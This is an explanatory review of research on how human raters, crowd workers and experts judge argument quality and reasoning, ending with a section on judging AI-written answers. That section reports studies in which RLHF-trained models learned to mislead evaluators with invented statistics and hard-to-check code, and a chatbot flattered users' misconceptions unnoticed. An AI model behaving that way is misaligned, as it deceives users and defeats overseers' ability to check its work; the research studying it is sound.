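In *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores* (Lesterhuis, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022), 64 people compared argumentative essays by Flemish secondary school students and briefly explained each choice. About a third were student teachers with no experience of marking. The rest were mostly teachers, teacher trainers and professional examiners. They mentioned argumentation in 57% of the 2,599 comparisons, organisation in 56%, language use in 23% and layout in 17%.

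The researchers sorted the raters into four types by what they tended to mention. One type often added comments on language, another on the use of sources, and a third on nearly everything. The fourth rarely mentioned anything except argumentation and organisation. Neither years of experience nor occupation predicted a rater's type. Type explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in whether a rater mentioned a given feature, so the particular pair of essays may have mattered more than who was reading them. In earlier research described in the study, raters more often cited spelling and grammar when comparing poor texts, and the writer's sense of audience when comparing good ones.

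Other evidence suggests that experience does matter. Egelandsdal and Færstad cite an earlier law study in which less experienced examiners relied more on surface features. Chambers and Cunningham describe a study in which mathematicians and educated non-mathematicians judged written explanations of what a proof is. The two groups' rankings correlated only modestly, and the non-mathematicians did not produce a reliable ranking.

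These findings may be compatible, because anyone who has been to school can comment on an essay's organisation, but judging an account of proof requires knowledge of mathematics. Lesterhuis and colleagues recorded only what raters said had influenced them, and a student teacher and an examiner can both write "better arguments" but mean quite different things.

### Arguments for conclusions the rater likes

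Raters' own opinions also affect their ratings. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, asked 112 Americans to rate how true they found eight political claims on a seven-point scale. They then rated a 75-word argument for each claim from 1 to 6 for how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Half the arguments were good, and half were inconsistent, with evidence against the conclusion in the middle.

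Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. Each extra point of belief in the claim added 0.20, so people who found a claim extremely true rated the argument for it about 1.2 points higher than people who found it extremely false. The researchers conclude that belief had a larger effect than quality. But they compared the effect of the full range of belief with the effect of a fairly mild flaw, and more seriously flawed arguments might have reversed the result.

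Belief raised the ratings of good and inconsistent arguments by about the same amount. Wolfe and Kurby (2016) found something similar in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*. Students read one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence and judged whether the reason supported the claim. One unsound argument was that television violence doesn't cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males.

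Wolfe and Kurby separated two ways in which belief might affect such judgments. Students might become worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, or they might simply become readier to call any argument sound. Two standard measures capture the difference:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

C = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The hit rate is the share of sound arguments that a student accepts, the false alarm rate is the share of unsound arguments they accept, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A student who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones has a d′ of 1.09, as does a student who accepts 60% and 20%. They are equally good at telling the two kinds apart, but the second is stricter, with a C of 0.29 compared with −0.29 for the first. In the first experiment, students' beliefs had no detectable effect on how well they told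 sound arguments from unsound ones (d′), but students were stricter (had a higher C) when they disagreed with the claim.

Earlier research on formal syllogisms often suggested that belief also affects how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a reanalysis which found that this apparent effect may come from unsuitable statistics.

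The bias may not apply equally to arguments for and against a position. *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* reports four studies in which people's attitudes affected how persuasive they found arguments for a position in all 12 tests, but arguments against it in only three of 12.

Letting belief affect a rating isn't always irrational. Deans-Browne and colleagues cite a Bayesian model by Hahn and Oaksford in which prior belief should affect how strong an argument seems. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose half of all sources are reliable and always report the truth, while the rest report at random. By Bayes' theorem, a source that backs a claim the reader thinks 90% likely is reliable with probability:

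(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

If the reader thinks the claim is only 10% likely, the result is 0.17. So it can be reasonable to trust evidence less when it supports an unlikely conclusion. But this defence doesn't apply when raters are asked whether a conclusion follows from premises they have been told to accept.

In the first study in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019), 924 visitors to a research website judged 16 political syllogisms. Each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point political scale multiplied the odds of accepting a conservative argument, relative to a liberal one, by 1.49. A very conservative person is three steps from the middle, which makes a factor of about 3.3 (1.49³). An argument's being sound multiplied the odds of accepting it by 8.6. Soundness therefore had a larger effect than politics, though the effect of politics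 was still considerable for people at the extremes.

These studies used students, website visitors and online participants, so they don't show whether logic teachers would be less biased. The forced-choice study can't show this either, because few people have strong feelings about flying licences. In a puzzle like that, the rater's own answer is the closest thing to a prior belief, so a rater who has already got 25% may well favour a rationale that reaches the same answer.

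### What has been tried against these effects

Most simple remedies for political bias have failed. Gampa and colleagues told participants to assume that the premises were true and to judge only whether the conclusion followed. In their second study, participants first practised on four easy arguments and saw the correct answer after each one. The bias remained, and participants judged only 53% of the political arguments correctly. Four practice items are very little training, so a full course in logic might have a different effect. In *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), bonuses for correct answers also did not reduce the effect of ideology.

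Forced choice between two texts removes differences in strictness, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same text. If a rater's belief in the conclusion adds the same amount to the scores of good and bad arguments, it should also cancel out when both texts support the same conclusion, but not when they support opposite ones. On Deans-Browne and colleagues' figures, an inconsistent argument for a claim the rater finds extremely true would beat a good argument for one they find extremely false by about half a point (1.2 − 0.68). This estimate is calculated only from average scores, and an experiment would have to confirm it.

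Another approach is to remove or equalize distracting features before raters see the text. Typing up exam answers removes differences in handwriting, and Trouche and colleagues kept their edited arguments about equal in length. This is harder to do with structure, because rearranging an argument can change how good its reasoning is.

The tax law examiners in the Norwegian study had to explain each choice in writing, which might slow raters down enough to read properly. Their typical times ranged from about 2 to 22 minutes per comparison, and four of the six papers with large discrepancies still came from tax law, including the schematic one that rose to an A. The tax papers were also longer, so this wasn't a fair test of written explanations. Egelandsdal and Færstad suggest examiner training or a structured form of explanation that gives legal reasoning its proper weight, but they expect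 either to use up much of the time that comparisons are supposed to save.

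## Can many crowd workers stand in for a few experts?

A large enough panel of crowd workers can be as consistent as a few experts, but it may be less accurate if the workers tend to make the same mistakes. It also may not be cheaper, because matching one expert can take five or more workers.

### How many workers match an expert?

For averaged scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimate. On overall quality in the Dagstuhl corpus, where alpha was 0.14 among crowd workers and 0.44 among experts, it gave about 0.62 for the average of ten workers and 0.70 for the average of three experts. With 15 workers, the crowd catches up:

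(15 × 0.14) / (1 + 14 × 0.14) = 0.71

So it takes about 15 crowd workers to match three experts, or five per expert. This ratio depends heavily on the material. For the debate posts in GAQCorpus, where the alphas were 0.17 and 0.25, two crowd workers would be more reliable than one expert. Low alphas for single workers aren't unusual. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports alphas between 0.15 and 0.3 for crowd workers who judged whether statements were true.

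Using alpha in this formula is an approximation. Wong and Paritosh explain that the formula strictly applies to the intraclass correlation and to averages of numerical scores. The approximation worked well in their word-similarity data, predicting 0.946 for an average of 13 ratings, compared with an observed value of 0.940. But they know of no equivalent formula for majority votes, so forced choice needs a different calculation.

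### Majority votes

Suppose n raters vote on which of two rationales has the better answer. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance that the majority is right = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i above n/2

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i raters out of n. The French mathematician Condorcet concluded in 1785 that majority votes become more accurate as raters are added if p is above one half, and less accurate if p is below it.

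In the forced-choice study by Marcoci and colleagues, crowd workers were right 62.2% of the time overall, but only 36% of the time on the second problem about criticising an argument.

| Independent voters | Each right 62.2% of the time | Each right 36% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 36% |
| 3 | 68% | 30% |
| 7 | 75% | 22% |
| 15 | 84% | 13% |

By this calculation, seven novices together would slightly beat a single expert's 74.4%. On the nine problems that both groups rated, single novices scored 66% and experts 76%, and five novices together would reach 78%.

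But the crowd workers agreed with one another more than their accuracy can explain, so they probably tended to make mistakes on the same pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that workers are right 80% of the time on straightforward pairs, which make up 60% of the total, and 35% of the time on misleading pairs. A single worker then averages 62%. A majority of seven would be right on 97% of the straightforward pairs but only 20% of the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy would be 66%, compared with 75% if each worker independently had a 62% chance of being right on every pair. A huge panel would get every straightforward pair right and every misleading pair wrong, so it would score 60%, slightly worse than one worker.

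Voting seems to have improved accuracy only slightly. Single crowd workers were right 65% of the time, as an unweighted average over the 17 problems. Majorities of three were right 68% of the time, according to the 2022 version of the paper, and would have been right about 70% of the time if the votes had been independent. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the paper report slightly different results for the experts.

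### Giving better workers more weight

A simple majority counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how good each rater is without knowing the right answers:

1. Take the majority answer for each item as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the provisional truth to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of error.
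3. Use Bayes' theorem to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item, so that raters with fewer errors count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose the method has estimated that one worker is 90% accurate and two others are 60% accurate. The first worker picks rationale A and the other two pick B. If both rationales were equally likely to be better at the outset, the odds in favour of A are:

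(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.4)² = 9 / 2.25 = 4

A therefore has an 80% chance of being the better one, although it lost the vote.

MACE, which Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, uses a simpler model of the rater. In this model, a worker either knows the answer to an item or responds out of habit, for example by always clicking "2". MACE estimates how often each worker knows the answer, again by alternating between estimates for the workers and estimates for the items. It also estimates how certain each final answer is, so researchers can drop the least certain items.

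Both methods infer competence from agreement, so they fail when most raters share an error. If most workers accept a polished but wrong rationale, the few who notice the mistake will look incompetent and their ratings will count for less. The methods also treat reasonable differences of opinion as mistakes, and they need enough ratings from each worker to estimate an error rate.

Weighting didn't clearly help with ratings of argument quality. Wachsmuth and colleagues combined their ten crowd ratings per argument by a plain average and by MACE, and compared both with the experts' scores. The plain average agreed better with the experts on nine of the 15 dimensions and MACE on five, with a tie on overall quality. Mean alpha across the dimensions was 0.36 for the plain average and 0.32 for MACE. But MACE did better where the plain average had done worst, raising alpha from 0.13 to 0.31 for effectiveness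 and from −0.17 to 0.19 for global sufficiency.

### Comparing real panels

Several studies have compared a crowd panel with experts on the same items. In *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (Stab, Miller and Gurevych, 2018), the task was to decide whether a sentence from the web gave a reason for or against a topic, or neither. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), workers labelled hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied ratings of climate news. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed ratings of news summaries.

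| Task | Crowd workers | Experts | Match between the two panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of debate posts | 10 | 3 | alpha 0.43 |
| Spotting arguments | 7 | 2 | kappa 0.72 |
| Hostility to immigrants | 3 or 6 | 1 | kappa 0.73 |
| Credibility of climate news | 15 | 3 journalists | correlation 0.87 |
| Credibility of climate news | 15 | 3 climate scientists | correlation 0.72 |
| Quality of summaries | 5 | 3 | correlation 0.01 to 0.07 |

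These measures aren't interchangeable, but how well a panel matches the experts depends at least as much on the task and the experts' criteria as on the panel's size.

In Stab and colleagues' study, the crowd agreed with the experts as well as the two experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.72 in both cases, but the comparison favored the crowd. The researchers had left out sentences on which MACE was unsure, and they compared the crowd with labels that the experts had settled on together, which probably contain fewer errors than either expert's own labels. Kappa ranged from 0.58 for sentences about the death penalty to 0.89 for school uniforms. Deciding whether a sentence contains a reason is also much easier than deciding whether the reason is good.

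To test whether fewer crowd ratings of argument quality would be enough, Wachsmuth and colleagues split their ten ratings per argument into two groups of five. For overall quality, one group had an alpha of 0.43 with the experts and the other had 0.28. For cogency, the alphas were 0.38 and 0.05. They concluded that five ratings were too few and that ten might be enough. The results show that relying on five is risky, but the study had only one panel of ten, so it can't show how much another panel of ten would differ.

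Researchers can estimate how many crowd workers they need per item without hiring experts. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, collected 18 labels for each of 98 online comments, recording which side of an issue the writer took. They divided the labels into two groups of nine, combined each group with MACE, and treated the results as two "experts from the crowd". They then drew smaller samples from each group to see how agreement changed with panel size. They chose five workers and a strict confidence threshold, which gave a kappa of 0.58. This procedure measures only reliability, since two crowd panels can easily make the same mistake.

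### When the experts disagree

The news study shows how much can depend on which experts set the standard. Bhuiyan and colleagues chose 50 popular articles about climate and the environment, and every rater scored each article's credibility from 1 to 5. The raters were three climate scientists, three journalists, 49 students (mostly from journalism and media schools) and 26 freelancers from the Upwork platform.

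The average of 15 crowd ratings correlated at about 0.87 with the journalists' average but only 0.72 with the scientists'. Going from 15 to 25 raters brought the crowd no closer to the scientists, probably because the average of 15 ratings was already reliable. Alpha was 0.44 among the students and 0.48 among the freelancers, for which the Spearman–Brown formula gives a 15-rating average a reliability of 0.92 or 0.93, so more raters could add very little.

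Given each group's reliability, the crowd's ratings should have correlated at about 0.93 with the journalists' and 0.91 with the scientists' if the crowd and the experts had used the same criteria. The actual correlation was close to this for the journalists but well below it for the scientists. The two expert groups' ratings also correlated at only 0.77 with each other. In their written explanations, scientists put more emphasis on accuracy and evidence, while journalists put more on the publication's reputation and professional standards. The crowd may have agreed more with the journalists because crowd workers can recognise a well-known newspaper more easily than a misused climate study.

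Each expert group had only three people, so a single member could have affected these results. One of the scientists had a background in social science and agreed less with the other two. But if the only experts had been journalists, 15 crowd workers would have looked like an excellent substitute for experts.

Narayanan found that the crowd's scores were almost unrelated to the experts' scores. The data came from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries produced by 16 computer systems, which each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For coherence, the averaged scores had a reliability of 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, but the correlation between the two averages was 0.04.

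Each crowd worker's scores had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the workers weren't clicking at random. But their scores depended on which article a summary was about and hardly at all on which system had written it, while the experts' scores differed clearly between systems. Adding workers would have made the average scores more consistent without making them useful for ranking the systems.

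Narayanan warns against blaming the workers. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, while the crowd rated once. The experts' alpha was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. The workers had also passed a screening, spoke English as a first language and earned an average of $12 an hour. So the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the procedure.

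### Sorting instead of comparing every pair

Forced choice is expensive when several workers judge every comparison. To reduce the expense, Marcoci and colleagues tested a sorting procedure that uses an AVL tree.

The first rationale goes at the top of the tree. Raters compare each new rationale with the one at the top, and the new one moves left if it loses or right if it wins. They then compare it with the next rationale on that side, and continue until it reaches an empty place. Software rebalances the tree as it grows, so no branch becomes much longer than the rest. Reading the finished tree from left to right gives a ranking from worst to best.

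Marcoci and colleagues' estimate of 1,993 ratings for 100 rationales equals 3 × 100 × log₂ 100, so it seems to allow for three workers on each comparison. The figure of 4,950 ratings for every possible pair allows for only one. By the same formula, the tree saves ratings only when there are more than about 30 rationales. With 16, about as many as most problems in the study had, the tree would need 192 ratings and the full set of pairs only 120.

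The researchers checked the method on their existing data by measuring how well each ranking correlated with a reference ranking.

| Method | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, one rater | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Tree, three workers or two experts | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Tree, one rater | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Each comparison in the tree needs several raters because there are few chances to correct a mistake. A rationale that wrongly loses its first comparison goes to the wrong half of the tree and is never compared with most of the rationales it should have beaten. In a set of 16, a new rationale faces about four comparisons. If a single rater makes the right choice 80% of the time, all four comparisons will be right only 41% of the time. With a majority vote of three independent raters, that rises to 64%.

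The correlations compare two rankings built from the same ratings. The reference ranking used all three workers' choices on every pair, and the tree reused some of those choices. A correlation of 0.91 therefore shows that the tree loses little information from the full set of comparisons, but not that either ranking is right.

Sorting also relies on transitive preferences (A over B and B over C implies A over C). Marcoci and colleagues found that these held for 73.9% of sets of three rationales among crowd workers and 90.35% among experts. They cite figures of 96.2% and 99% for two earlier collections of shorter arguments. The crowd's figure is slightly below the 75% expected from tossing a coin, since six of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are transitive. But the crowd workers agreed with one another far too often to have been guessing, so the study may have counted transitivity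 differently. If it looked only at cases where A had beaten B and B had beaten C, for example, chance would be 50%.

### Which panel costs less?

Marcoci and colleagues paid crowd workers US$10 an hour and experts about A$40 an hour. Combining these rates with the mean time per comparison gives the cost of one choice:

crowd worker: $10 × 29.9 / 3,600 = $0.083

expert: A$40 × 26.77 / 3,600 = A$0.30, or about US$0.21 at the exchange rate of mid-2019

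One expert choice therefore cost as much as two and a half crowd choices. Five independent novices could match an expert on the nine shared problems, but they would cost 42 cents, twice as much as the expert. They would be cheaper only if the expert charged more than about $56 an hour, as many lawyers and doctors do. These figures exclude recruitment and platform fees. A few very long pauses may also have inflated the crowd's mean time. With median times, five workers would cost about the same as one expert.

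The news study paid each crowd rater $150 and each expert $300 to rate 50 articles, so fifteen crowd raters cost $2,250 and three experts cost $900. The usual argument for crowds is that experts are scarce, which holds even when experts are affordable. Bhuiyan and colleagues recruited just three experts of each kind, partly because experts had other commitments.

Crowds make more financial sense for very short tasks with thousands of items. Stab and colleagues paid 1.2 cents per label, and each label took a little under six seconds. With seven workers per sentence, each sentence cost 8.4 cents before fees, and the whole collection of more than 25,000 sentences cost $2,774.

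Researchers can also use the crowd to decide where an expert is needed. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, a subject expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of 120 comments, and on 96.3% of the comments where the workers agreed unanimously. A researcher could accept the unanimous labels and pay an expert to label the rest. This would save money on comments like these, but it would miss reasoning errors that nearly everyone makes.

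### Choosing and training the workers

A panel can be smaller if each worker is more reliable. If screening or clearer instructions raised the reliability of a single crowd worker from 0.14 to 0.25, matching the three Dagstuhl experts would take seven workers instead of 15.

*Needle in a Haystack* (2022) suggests that some crowd workers are consistent raters. Mechanical Turk workers had to pass qualification tasks before they rated summaries. Agreement (alpha) was 0.44 in the best group and 0.36 in the next. Three researchers who did the same task agreed with each other less than the workers in either group did.

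Screening workers by how well they agree with each other is risky, however. In *Ranking Entities in the Age of Two Webs* (2015), alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.46 when the researchers removed workers who disagreed with the majority in more than 41.2% of cases. Some of those workers were no doubt careless, but the rule would also remove someone who regularly noticed what the others missed, and alpha would still rise. Test questions with known answers avoid this problem, though a worker who passes them could still use a chatbot for the ratings that follow.

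It may be worth asking crowd workers whether they have training in reasoning. Habernal and colleagues gave 173 people on Mechanical Turk ten questions each about arguments with an unstated assumption. One argument was that marijuana isn't a gateway drug because milk isn't one, even though most people drink it as children. Participants had to choose whether the argument assumes that milk is similar to marijuana or that milk is not marijuana. It assumes that they are similar, which is why it is a bad argument. Participants averaged 79.8% correct, but those who reported extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. General education and familiarity with the topic made almost no difference.

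People who choose to study logic may already have been better at such questions, so this doesn't show that training would improve other workers. Voting could also make up much of the difference, since a majority of three average participants would score 89% if their errors were independent.

Changing the task can help untrained workers agree. Hakimi and colleagues first asked workers a single broad question about hostility to immigrants, and their chance-corrected agreement (alpha) was only 0.175. They then split it into two yes-or-no questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. In the next pilot, alpha was 0.49. The six workers in that pilot had passed a 50-comment test, however, so the new questions may not account for all of the improvement.

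Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest matching the instructions to the kind of expertise a project needs. Workers could judge a report on a press conference by the journalists' standards, and a report on a new scientific finding by its evidence, as the scientists did. They also found that Democrats' ratings were closer to the experts' than other workers' ratings were, so choosing workers by party would have raised agreement on these articles. But the background factors together explained no more than 16% of the variation in workers' errors, and the political pattern may not hold for subjects other than climate.

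## How well do people judge reasoning written by an AI?

The best-known human ratings in AI development are preference labels, for which a rater must choose between two answers from a language model. People may also mark each step of a solution right or wrong, or grade finished answers to measure how good a model is. Mistakes in grading give the model the wrong score, and the model learns from the same mistakes if they appear in its training labels.

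### How a rater's mistake becomes a reward

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe the usual way to train on preferences. The labels first train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The scores have to predict the raters' choices through this formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a larger gap predicts a clearer preference. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, while keeping it close to an earlier version of itself.

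In the forced-choice study by Marcoci and colleagues, crowd workers chose the worse answer 64% of the time on one problem about criticising an argument. If those choices had been training labels, the reward model would have learned to score the worse answer higher by:

ln(0.64 / 0.36) = 0.58

Training would then have pushed the language model towards whatever made the worse answers attractive, including on questions that no rater ever saw.

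Random errors by careless raters do much less damage than mistakes that most raters share. Suppose attentive raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one 90% of the time, which gives the right answer a score lead of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If they choose at random on a fifth of the pairs, the 90% falls to 82% and the lead to 1.5, but the right answer still scores higher. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not shared ones.

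Preference labels also reflect much more than reasoning. Raters usually get few instructions beyond being asked which output is better. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and asks for health advice. A good reply should be accurate, send the user to a doctor if necessary, and avoid causing panic. One rater may put accuracy first and another reassurance, and the label doesn't record which. A reassuring but badly reasoned reply can therefore win even if no rater misjudged its reasoning.

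When raters label individual steps, a model can't earn full reward for reaching a right answer by a bad argument. But if a rater misses a subtle mistake and marks the step as sound, the model is rewarded for the mistake.

### Fewer clues on the surface

Nearly all the results on novices and experts so far come from text that people wrote. People who are unsure of an answer often write briefly or hesitantly. In the forced-choice study, length alone was a weak sign of accuracy.

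Language models show fewer signs of weak reasoning than human writers do. They write fluently about almost anything, and they rarely acknowledge that they can't solve a problem, as Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) note in *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of more than 5,000 AI-written proofs with human verdicts. Raters who rely on hesitation or muddle as a warning would have to check the argument instead.

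A right final answer may also be weaker evidence of good reasoning from an AI than from a pupil. Fewer than 3% of the right answers in the school data came with flawed reasoning. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a correct proof as well as a correct final answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8% lower and OpenAI's o3 almost 30% lower, so many of o3's right answers came with bad proofs. The comparison is loose because a proof has to meet a higher standard than a pupil's explanation.

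*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provided early evidence that tone affects how people rate AI text. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or very confidently. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the answers, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

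Crowd workers missed some of the factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter. Across all the answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality score.

The researchers knew what they were testing when they did their own checks, so these aren't independent expert ratings. The correlation could also arise because good answers sound assured. But if raters mark down an accurate answer for its cautious tone, a reward model trained on their ratings would learn the same mistake. Llama 2, which was trained heavily on human preferences, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality.

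Workers also had difficulty judging one fault at a time. Some answers, included as an attention check, responded to a different question from the one on the screen. Workers rated these below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also marked them as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the question.

### When evaluators can't check everything

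In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure with a reward model described above. The researchers had people evaluate small language models before and after this training, without telling them which version they were seeing.

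In the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage. The model argued for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far too long to read in that time. In the programming task, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

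The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated the judgments of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit, and the other was based on votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human judgments, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators in a pilot had typically written two or three simple tests each, so this reasonably approximated how people checked programs.

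| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their output more often after training. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

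Evaluators worked at least as hard after the models were trained, but the output they were judging had changed. On programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and sometimes included invented statistics. The programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests more often, even when the programs were wrong.

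Nobody had told the models to mislead people. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, so the reward was the problem.

The models are very small by current standards, and evaluators in the reading task didn't have time to check thoroughly. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so the experiment can't show whether experts would have been misled too. It does show that a model can learn to get past a particular way of checking. Experts have habits too, and a logic teacher who skims for the right theorem could be as predictable as a student who writes three simple tests.

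### Questions beyond the rater's knowledge

More time doesn't help much if the rater lacks the background. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions used to test AI models, experts with PhDs answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts with web access answered only 34% correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a guide to AI benchmarks. These people were answering questions, not judging rationales, but a rater who can't find the answer with a search engine has little besides the explanation to judge by. The 31-point gap is three times the gap between logic teachers and crowd workers on reasoning problems.

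GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scores 96.3% on the 198 hardest questions. An expert who disagrees with it on one of these is probably wrong, so expert judgment is a poor way to find its remaining mistakes.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some science but not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. Each group had 25 people, and the groups saw different explanations. The table's figures for the share of wrong answers accepted were calculated from the published accuracy figures.

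| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument written afterwards for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. That seems too harsh on full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, so it apparently helped somewhat. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. It is clearer that no group did well. Even people who saw the full reasoning accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

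Students of digital circuits did worse in *Human-AI Interaction* (2026). On seven questions where no model's answer matched the official solution, they judged a wrong answer correct 68% of the time.

Explanations seem to help more when readers can check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people worked on LSAT questions with an AI's suggestions. They corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers when they saw its explanation and 27.5% when they saw only its answer. Unlike most chemistry exam questions, LSAT questions contain the information needed to solve them.

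*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices from the Prolific crowd work platform on decisions about tutoring. The novices more often followed the AI when it was wrong, while the tutors' scepticism sometimes led them to reject it when it was right. The novices' trust in the AI raised their overall accuracy. But a person can score well by always agreeing with a model that is usually right, without catching any of its errors, so studies need to report separately how many wrong answers raters catch.

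People may not notice that a chatbot is endorsing their misconceptions, even after working with it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and Kazemitabaar (2025) gave novices a problem-solving task and either a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions or one that corrected them. Only the correcting chatbot significantly improved performance, but people rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% didn't notice the flattery. A developer relying on such ratings would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

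### Experts who grade AI proofs

Experts do much better when the problem lies within their training. Dekoninck and colleagues personally recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect and could consult official solutions where these existed. They could also comment on single sentences, decline a proof outside their competence, or flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs. Partway through, they began to see AI-written notes on possible gaps as well.

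Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. About 43% of all the proofs were correct, so chance agreement would be about 51%, which gives a kappa of about 0.80. That is far above the 0.62 for logic teachers on human rationales, partly because the instructions specified which omissions a correct proof could contain. Mathematicians had disagreed about this when judging short textbook proofs.

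From the 90.4%, the researchers worked backwards to the error rate p of a single judge, assuming independent errors:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.904, so p ≈ 0.05

But most of the disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error in the proof. Both judges probably missed the same error sometimes, so the true error rate is likely somewhat higher.

Graders agree less on research-level mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (2025), specialists grade AI proofs from 0 to 3 for overall progress. When several people graded the same 18 questions, they gave identical grades 56.2% of the time (kappa 0.40) and were within one point 89.6% of the time. They mostly agreed on whether a proof succeeded, but agreed less on what had gone wrong when it failed. Normally the person who knows the question best grades the proofs, so the usual grades may be better than this test suggests.

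One response is to let experts withhold a verdict. For *RMA* (2026), a system that writes research proofs, at least three experts assessed each problem, and they could answer "inconclusive" if a step might be repairable or they could not confirm it. They were instructed to ignore style, length and their expectations about who had written the solution. A proof counted as correct only if every expert accepted it. Under this strict rule, three experts who each made independent mistakes on just 5% of proofs would unanimously reach the right verdict on only 86% of them (0.95³), and nearly all the rest would end as inconclusive.

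### When the answer key is wrong

Expert mistakes also get into tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, each with an expert-approved answer. The research company FutureHouse compared its chemistry and biology answers with published papers and found about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers did their own check and estimated 18%. By either estimate, a model or rater with perfect knowledge would have many correct answers marked wrong. The expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

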